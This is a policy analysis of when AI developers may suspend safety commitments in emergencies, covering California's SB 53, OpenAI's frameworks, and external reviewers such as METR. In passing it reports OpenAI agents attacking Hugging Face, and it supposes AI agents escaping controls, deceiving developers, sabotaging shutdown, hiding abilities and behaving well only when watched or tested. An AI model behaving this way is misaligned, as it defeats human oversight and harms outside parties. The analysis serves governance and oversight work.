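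The developer must also follow its own rules for making amendments. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company updates it. If the framework promises that the board will approve changes, the company must keep that promise. If the chief executive amended the framework without the board's approval, the amendment would probably not be a defence to a claim that the company had violated its framework. In a fast-moving emergency, this requirement may be the strongest check in the law.

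Even before the developer publishes, the act forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. If a journalist asks on January 10 whether the model screens every biology question, the developer may decline to answer, but it may not say yes.

Other duties can force an earlier disclosure:

| Event | Deadline under SB 53 | Who receives the information |
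|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified model | No later than the release | The public |
| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Material change to the framework | 30 days | The public |
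| Assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The first row matters most for the public health agency that wants a new model on the third day of a two-week test. Giving the agency the model to use counts as deploying it, so by that day the developer must publish a report summarising how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to fulfil its framework. The shortened testing should be apparent from the report.

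By contrast, switching off a safeguard is not in itself a critical safety incident. Most parts of the act's definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. If an AI agent escaped and broke into another company's computers without causing such harm, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception to get around the developer's controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services might therefore receive no report of either the suspension or an escape that followed it.

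### New York, Illinois and the European Union

A developer that complies with California's SB 53 may still violate another jurisdiction's law, because SB 53's duties add to those under other laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents is shorter than California's. Before relying on a policy amendment made under SB 53, a developer should check whether the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require it to follow its own policy, when it must publish a change, and whether an emergency alters either duty.

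In the European Union, the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models. Developers sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The version published in July 2025 commits them to sending any updated framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, within five business days of confirming the update. In the hospital example, the AI Office would see the amendment more than three weeks before California's deadline for publication. But it would receive the new text after the decision, and the developer could proceed without its approval.

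The Code can also require a developer to revisit its case for a model's safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to updating its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Switching off a safeguard the report relied on could easily provide such grounds. OpenAI also promises that if it finds it is not adhering to the Code, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct this.

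### OpenAI's two documents

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, remains in use. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it described the older one as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

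Both documents define a top level of hacking ability in similar terms, but they attach different promises to it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards (reported in Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, *Fortune*). The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent promise. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI judges acceptable.

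If the division holds, OpenAI could suspend its promise to halt development without violating its duty to comply with its SB 53 framework. It would violate that duty if it deployed a model it had judged too risky.

California could contest the division. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits this definition whatever OpenAI calls it. The newer document also refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. In OpenAI's favour, the act requires only one framework, and the company has clearly identified which document that is. OpenAI could also argue, on policy grounds, that developers would make fewer ambitious promises if each one exposed them to fines.

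Even if OpenAI is right, it would take a legal risk by secretly suspending a Preparedness Framework commitment. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern its official framework. A promise that OpenAI leaves on its website but ignores could mislead people.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in early 2026 tested what happens when a developer denies that its framework required a safeguard. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and as a precaution treated it as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company will not release a model rated High until safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2026).

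The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of these safeguards: those meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that SB 53 had made the commitment legally binding. OpenAI disputed the claim that it had violated the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

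OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods). OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It had set out this interpretation of the framework in the safety report published with the model.

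Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It assumed the model had High hacking ability without definitive evidence, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have applied the safeguards. This does not prove a violation, because the framework may have required both abilities. But a duty to comply with an ambiguous commitment does little to constrain a developer if the developer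 can decide later what the commitment means.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty is publicly known. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, raised the issue again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. But those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack is weak evidence about it.

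California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

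No court has ruled on these claims. If the state succeeds, a developer could face legal action for departing from a safety promise outside its SB 53 framework. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus injunctions and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An injunction could matter more to OpenAI than the fines, because it could force the company to change how it works. But the state sued four months after the attack, and many emergency suspensions would be over by then.

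### What a developer may do without asking anyone

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires a developer to get an official's permission before it loosens a safeguard, but a company may have made separate promises to a government. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports, for example, that OpenAI made concessions on safety to the Attorney General when it restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's lawyers would need to check whether those terms require notice or consent.

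Under SB 53, whether a developer may lawfully suspend a commitment depends mainly on what it wrote beforehand. An urgent repair that replaces one safeguard with another is lawful if the framework permits substitutes of equal strength. If the framework names a specific safeguard and permits no substitute, the repair could be a breach even if it made the model safer. A competitor's reckless release does not excuse a departure from the framework unless the framework has a clause covering such releases or the developer adds one. SB 53 does not require a developer with revenue of $500 million or less to follow a framework, but the developer must still avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

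The law thus encourages developers to amend a commitment rather than openly suspend it, although outsiders can judge a suspension more easily. A developer could correct this by writing a suspension procedure into its SB 53 framework before any emergency. The procedure could name who must approve a suspension, require publication within a day and end the suspension on a set date unless someone with authority renews it. SB 53 would then make those terms enforceable, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty if the developer left the safeguard off past that date without a renewal.

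## Testing the claim that there is an emergency

A suspension procedure should specify what a developer must show before using it. Nobody seems to have published a test for suspending an AI safety commitment, but international law has one for a similar problem. A state that breaks an international obligation sometimes pleads necessity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the plea fails unless breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril" and did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community.

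Other people's interests matter here too, because a developer makes its promises to the public. Adapted to AI, the test becomes five questions:

1. Is the harm grave and imminent?
2. Would suspending this commitment reduce it?
3. Is there a less drastic measure?
4. Can anyone undo the action?
5. Can someone else check the claimant's evidence?

### Harm, remedy and smaller steps

A developer should be able to say who would be hurt, how badly and by when. Losing customers to a competitor does not count as a grave harm. A harm is imminent if it would happen before the ordinary procedure could finish.

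Suppose a public health agency wants a new model on the third day of a two-week test. If infections double every four days, they will rise almost sevenfold before the test ends, so anyone can calculate the harm of waiting. If the agency wants the model to plan next winter's vaccinations, the developer can finish the test first. The agency's case counts are good evidence because they come from outside the company and other epidemiologists can check them.

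The second question is easy to overlook in a crisis, because a terrible epidemic doesn't prove that a particular safeguard is making it worse. A developer could test this by running a sample of the hospitals' real requests with the safeguard on and off, and having doctors compare the answers. It should also try the requests on tools the hospitals already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison for measuring the marginal risk of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and reports that most evaluations still don't make it systematically. The same comparison would measure the benefit of a suspension, since the hospitals gain nothing from one if a model already on sale answers their requests equally well.

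Many claims that a competitor has created an emergency fail because the competitor's dangerous model remains just as dangerous after a second developer drops its own safeguards. The second developer would have to show that its model could help people defend themselves, and that they can't get this help while the safeguards are on.

For the third question, a decider can borrow a list from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), although it was drawn up for the opposite purpose. The paper sets out ways to restrict a dangerous model without shutting it down. A developer can admit only approved users, limit the number of requests, remove a feature or forbid certain uses. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company caps requests from everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

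A developer can loosen a safeguard in steps. For example, it could exempt ten named hospitals from its biology screening, for one type of question and with a daily limit, while still screening everyone else. A developer that asks for a broader exemption should explain why a smaller one would fail. The best evidence is that it tried the smaller exemption and the screening still blocked urgent requests.

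### Evidence that someone else can check

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department acted on a claimed emergency that outsiders could not properly examine. It barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. This was an emergency stop rather than a suspension of safety commitments, but anyone deciding on either would have the same difficulty examining the claim.

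According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order contained no specific details of the danger. Officials had offered only "verbal evidence" that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability.

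Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had also read the Amazon researchers' findings. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports her view that the prompts drew out abilities that defenders need and were not a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards). Her opinion is better evidence than Anthropic's. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the findings, and the government may have had information that neither of them saw.

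Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that whether the order was wise depended on "who you believe" about how serious the flaw was, and he criticised the lack of due process for the company. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*), but that does not settle whether the danger was real on June 12.

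A developer that claims an emergency should give the evidence for its claim, such as logs, prompts and test results, to an expert it did not choose. The expert should be able to repeat the main test. The developer may have good reason not to publish a working attack, but it can let one trusted person reproduce it.

Whoever decides also depends on developers being willing to share bad news. Ma reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said on X that the June order might make developers less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. If he is right, officials will have less evidence in the next emergency.

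Claims about a rival's unreleased system are the hardest to check. Under OpenAI's framework, in a passage quoted by Stelling and colleagues, its advisory group is to judge the existing level of risk by looking at models that others have deployed and "public evidence" of their safeguards. An unreleased model has no deployment to examine and usually little public evidence. The claimant can't test the model, and may know only of a rumour, a leaked memo or a large order of chips. The rival could supply the missing information, but it may want to impress investors with its progress while keeping its methods secret. Even a perfect account of the model's abilities wouldn't show what safeguards it will have at release, because the rival may not have chosen them yet.

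The rival may also change its plans, as OpenAI did when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If a competitor had loosened its safeguards in September to prepare for that release, it would have given up protection for nothing.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the company's competitor clause and its four conditions. It describes the trigger for the clause as another developer's release of a high-risk system, whereas the framework itself refers to a rival that might "develop or release" one. The announcement's wording is safer because outsiders can test a model once it is released.

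Before a release, a decider could confidentially ask the rival to confirm the claim, or ask a government body that has tested both companies' models. If neither can confirm it, the decider should wait. Meanwhile, the claimant can prepare its case and have a narrow suspension ready for the day of the release.

### Numbers or judgement

Some of the triggers lawmakers have proposed for emergency stops are numerical. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) settle on a threshold of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they say is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters.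 Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that another House bill would let officials intervene after 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or after events such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown.

A numerical threshold is known in advance and hard to interpret loosely, since a company that stands to lose $20 million cannot pass that off as a billion-dollar disaster. But the choice of number is partly arbitrary. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or linking a model's capabilities to them.

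A trigger that counts actual deaths works only after people have died. *The Frontier Act* and SB 53 avoid this by counting "foreseeable" harm, but someone has to forecast that harm, so applying even a precise numerical threshold requires judgement.

These triggers are also a poor test for a suspension because they are based on harm that an AI system does or might do, whereas a suspension is supposed to prevent harm that usually has another cause. Almost any serious epidemic or war will kill more than 50 people. If that many deaths were enough to justify a suspension, a developer could switch off its biology screening in a bad flu season without showing that this would save anyone.

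Incident counts can mislead as well. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that reports of AI systems escaping their controls could become rarer either because models have stopped trying to escape or because they have learned to try only when nobody is watching. A developer that cites six months without such reports as proof that it can safely loosen a control has not ruled out the second explanation.

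Standards that rely on judgement are more flexible than numerical thresholds. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal from November 2026, would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". This wording could cover the theft of a dangerous model's weights before anyone had used them to hurt people, which a count of deaths would miss.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a risk-management website, objects that the phrase does not specify what evidence would be enough, and makes the same objection to California's proposal to allow shutdowns in an "emergency". The article relied on summaries, so the full texts may eventually be clearer, but its objection is sound. Without criteria, an official must decide under pressure, and it is hard to establish afterwards whether the decision was wrong. Klaassen and Frazier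 (2026) make a similar criticism of proposed kill switches in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, where they call the justified use of these switches "dangerously unclear". Vagueness about when a developer may suspend its commitments would favour the developer, which could describe almost any serious problem as immediate.

A suspension procedure can set a numerical minimum for the gravity of the harm and base its other conditions on observable facts. For example, a developer might be allowed to request a suspension of its biology screening only after a public health authority had declared an emergency and hospitals had documented urgent requests that the screening blocked. Someone would still have to judge whether the suspension was worth the risk, but the developer could not start the process just by saying it was worried.

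### False claims and delay

Any test will turn away some real emergencies if it is strict and accept some false claims if it is lenient. The following calculation is illustrative because nobody has measured the rates it uses.

Suppose developers claim an emergency 100 times and 5 of the claims are true. The developers review their own claims, accepting 95% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. On average, they grant 4.75 justified suspensions (95% of 5) and 28.5 unjustified ones (30% of 95). About 14% of the suspensions they grant are justified, even though they accept nearly every true claim, because false claims are much more common.

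Suppose an independent review accepts 95% of real emergency claims and 5% of false ones. If it receives 5 real claims and 95 false ones, it will grant an average of 4.75 suspensions for real emergencies and 4.75 for false ones, so half of the suspensions will be justified.

The independent review takes longer, however. Let B be the benefit of a justified suspension that starts at once, C the harm from an unjustified one, and f the fraction of B that the delay destroys. Compared with the developer's own review, the independent review prevents 23.75 unjustified suspensions, which avoids harm of 23.75 × C. The delay loses a benefit of 4.75 × f × B. The independent review is worth having when 23.75 × C is greater than 4.75 × f × B, which simplifies to C/B being greater than f/5.

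If the delay destroys half the benefit, f/5 is 0.1. The independent review then does better than the developer whenever the harm from an unjustified suspension is more than a tenth of the benefit of a prompt, justified one.

Refusing every claim would sometimes be better. The suspensions granted under independent review have a total value of 4.75 × (1 − f) × B − 4.75 × C, which is negative once C/B exceeds 1 − f. If f is one half, the developer should decide when C/B is below 0.1, an independent reviewer should decide when it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and nobody should grant suspensions on evidence this unreliable when it is above 0.5.

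The table changes one input at a time. Delay destroys half the benefit except in the second row.

| Input changed | Independent review beats the developer's when C/B is above | Refusing every claim is best when C/B is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Delay destroys 10% of the benefit | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Developer accepts 15% of false claims | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50 of the 100 claims are real | 1.90 | 9.50 |
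| Reviewer accepts 60% of real claims | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Reviewer accepts 20% of real claims | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The share of emergency claims that are real makes the biggest difference. If half are real, the developer should decide even when an unjustified suspension does as much harm as a justified one does good. A faster reviewer is useful in a much wider range of cases, so there is good reason to pay for one who is on call.

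Review can stop being the best choice if the reviewer rejects many real emergencies. If the reviewer accepts 60% of them, review is still best for some values of C/B, but at 20% it never is. At that rate, whenever review would do better than letting the developer decide, refusing every suspension would do better still and take none of the reviewers' time. Such a reviewer is plausible, because people may blame a reviewer for approving a suspension that ends badly and never hear about the patients whom a refusal harmed.

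The calculation also treats the number of false claims as fixed, but developers would probably make fewer weak claims if they expected an outsider to check them. After a few years, most of the remaining claims might be real, and the review might look like a waste of time, even though abolishing it could bring the false claims back.

### Acts that nobody can undo

The harm from a mistaken suspension depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose a decider thinks an emergency is real with probability p, and let B be the benefit of a justified suspension and C the harm from a mistaken one. Granting the suspension is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means p must be greater than C/(B + C). If the harm equals the benefit, the decider needs to be more than 50% sure the emergency is real. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the decider needs to be more than 90%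 sure, and if it is 99 times the benefit, more than 99% sure.

When a developer can switch a safeguard back on after two days, the harm from a mistake is limited to roughly those two days. The harm from releasing a model's weights has no such limit, because anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-source models from their proposals because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". A developer can't block a dangerous user or withdraw a feature if the model is running on someone else's computer.

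*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive pre-release testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones. It recommends lighter measures for models well below that level. In an emergency, a developer would be under pressure to cut this testing short. The tests have also become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish between a test and real use, so a few days of good results are weaker evidence than they appear.

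A general release of a model's weights can't really be a suspension of the promise to protect them, because that promise can never come back into force. A decider should therefore be very reluctant to approve one as an emergency measure. If hospitals need a model that works without an internet connection, the developer could install it on secured computers at a few of them.

Even a reversible suspension can have permanent effects. If someone obtains weapons advice while a developer's biology screening is suspended, restoring the screening won't take that advice back. The decider should consider what could leave the developer's control while the safeguard is off and, if that is worrying, ask for the suspension to cover fewer users or a shorter period.

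Reversibility also affects what the default should be when the evidence is unclear and time is short. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags a dangerous agent, staff must pause it unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing is a sensible default because staff can usually restart the agent if they were wrong. A safeguard, however, should normally stay on until the party claiming an emergency has made its case for suspending it.

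Refusing a suspension can do permanent harm, such as a patient's death. That harm counts as part of B, and it can justify a quick, limited suspension on incomplete evidence. It is a much weaker reason to release weights, because a decider who refuses can reverse the decision the next morning in light of new evidence.

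## Giving the decision to an external reviewer

An outside expert who checks a claimed emergency may have no say in how the developer responds. External reviewers can have four degrees of power over a suspension. The weakest is the right to be told that a safeguard is off. A reviewer may also have the right to advise the developer, to publish a disagreement with its decision, or to block the suspension.

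Suppose a developer wants to switch off its biology screening for every hospital in the country. A reviewer who only had to be informed would learn that the screening was off. An adviser could suggest starting with ten hospitals, and a reviewer free to publish could tell the public if the developer rejected that suggestion. Only a reviewer with the power to block the change could keep the screening on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found no AI laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

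### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to give embedded evaluators ongoing access. They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. In mid-October UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version as a promise.

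Evaluators have a good reason to want to work inside AI developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument also applies to suspensions, because someone who tests only finished models would not find out that staff had switched off monitoring of a training run.

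METR's team started work at Anthropic in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

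METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic has not announced that METR can stop a training run, a release or a suspension of safety commitments.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. METR is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use significant free computing credit from developers. Losing that credit would hurt its research, but much less than losing its income would.

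The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

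Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's right to publish addresses part of his complaint. His point about revocation still holds, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued agreement. A reviewer that refuses a suspension the company badly wants may soon lose its access.

### What a published disagreement can do

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the company's February 2026 risk report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic relied on a survey with problems in its sample size and framing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but METR thought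 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These reviews count against the idea that METR is too friendly with Anthropic to criticise it, but they are less encouraging about METR's speed. METR published its November review 113 days after the date of the models it discussed, by which time most emergency suspensions would be long over. Its staff could raise a concern with the developer much sooner in private, but the developer could ignore a private warning without harming its reputation.

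Redactions also weaken a reviewer whose only power is to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR could still share its main conclusions and reveal which depended on redacted evidence.

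A reviewer who can only publish disagreement has to persuade readers, which is hard when they can't see the evidence. A reviewer who can block the suspension could act on the same evidence without publishing it. Secrecy is therefore a stronger objection to relying on published disagreement than to giving a reviewer a veto, although a veto based on secret evidence requires the public to trust the reviewer more.

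*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that independent auditors in many fields examine non-public information and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on, and it argues that AI needs the same practice. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that the field is ready. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, an auditor has no standard for checking a company's claims about that risk.

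Even after months of privileged access, an external reviewer may be unable to settle whether a developer has reached a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's October assessment, which found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling due to AI, so there was still room to argue about whether the company had reached it, though Cotra thought it had.

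A suspension often depends on simpler facts. An embedded evaluator could check within hours whether the biology screening was blocking a hospital's requests, or whether the developer had switched it back on. The reviewer's judgement is much less certain when the safeguard is meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer.

Each external reviewer who holds a company's secrets gives thieves another place to steal them from. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company, which limits what a single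 leak could reveal.

An external reviewer may also have too few staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Emergencies make the shortage worse because someone has to be available at any hour. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four full-time staff, which would leave fewer than two of METR's six people for its other work at Anthropic. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so money may not be the main obstacle to hiring more. But it would still have to find people who understand frontier models and don't already work for a developer.

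### Auditors in the White House accord and in legislation

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep this pledge by hiring an auditor who visits once a year and learns of a suspension months after it ended.

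Two California bills address who is qualified to act as a reviewer. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, state-approved private bodies that would check AI systems, and AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors. Official approval could help a developer find a competent reviewer before an emergency and make it harder to choose a friendly one, but approval or registration does not in itself give a reviewer a veto. Anyone relying on either measure would need to check its current text to see whether review is compulsory and whether a reviewer can delay a decision.

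Laws that depend on auditors also need enough auditors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law requiring annual independent audits of large developers. She found that the certified assessors the proposal relies on do not exist yet. She also noted that the audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether it had redacted too much from its public reports. She suggested that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

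The table shows the most that an external reviewer can do about a suspension under the arrangements already in place or promised.

| Arrangement | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its policy | Be informed | Usually comes after the event |
| Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Advise | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
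| Anthropic's middle tier | Publish a disagreement | Less access than METR |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Publish a disagreement | Redactions, and access that depends on Anthropic |
| External reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | Publish a disagreement | They comment on a finished report |
| OpenAI's promised embedded evaluators | Depends on OpenAI's terms | Reuters reported that OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers publish |
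| Auditors under the White House accord | Be informed | Any further power depends on the company |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can block some of Anthropic's risk reports, but it is part of the company's own governance.

### Compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how an outsider could check whether a developer keeps its own promises. It distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company is following its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

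The study sets out six choices: who reviews, what they may see, how they test compliance, what the public learns, whether a failure delays anything, and when reviews happen. In the minimalist version, one of the four largest accounting firms reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but proceeds without waiting for the result. In the comprehensive version, the firm works with technical experts who can examine the company's systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

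Even the comprehensive review happens only every 12 months. Homewood and colleagues also list event-based reviews among the options, and these would suit suspensions better. A developer could promise that switching off a safeguard automatically starts a review. The reviewer would then check whether the right person had approved the suspension, whether it covered only the intended users, and whether the safeguard came back on time.

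External reviews would probably improve behaviour. The study cites research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and notes that they may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. According to the study, a trustworthy review of a rival's safeguards could also benefit competitors by showing that a competitor clause did not apply. But the confidentiality that makes a company willing to admit reviewers may prevent them from telling anyone else what they saw.

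Reviews require staff time as well as fees, and employees may censor themselves in front of an outsider. Sensitive information can also leak. One study cited by Homewood and colleagues found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Homewood and colleagues suggest logging every file a reviewer opens, dividing access among reviewers, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions are sensible for an annual review, but could delay a decision by hours in an emergency unless the developer has arranged them beforehand.

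A compliance review also checks only what the framework requires. If the framework lets the chief executive suspend any safeguard for any reason, the reviewer can confirm only that the chief executive signed the order. Judging whether the emergency justified the order is closer to an adequacy review and requires someone willing to second-guess the company.

### A reviewer with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning embedded evaluators into supervisors who could halt some of a laboratory's work. The laboratories would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would manage, so no company would pay its own supervisors directly. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to the board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

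A stop authority sits above these steps. Its holder would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. The holder could prevent the laboratory from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside an isolated test environment. The proposal also includes a fast right of appeal, a public record of every override, and a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

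The design doesn't equip the independent body for its role in an emergency stop. The body's suggested terms describe a panel of five to seven people that judges how well laboratories answer questions about who controls their systems. It would publish updates every six months and emergency statements when someone uses a stop. The terms don't give it the power to stop anything, and they don't provide for extending a stop at short notice. Anyone who adopted the proposal would have to give the body that power and a way to meet within a day.

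Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. They disclose this and report no outside funding. This interest is most relevant to their proposal that companies keep a record of every important decision, and less so to the stop authority. The evidence for the whole design is also thin. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, but its authors caution that these illustrations do not show that the same arrangements would work for AI.

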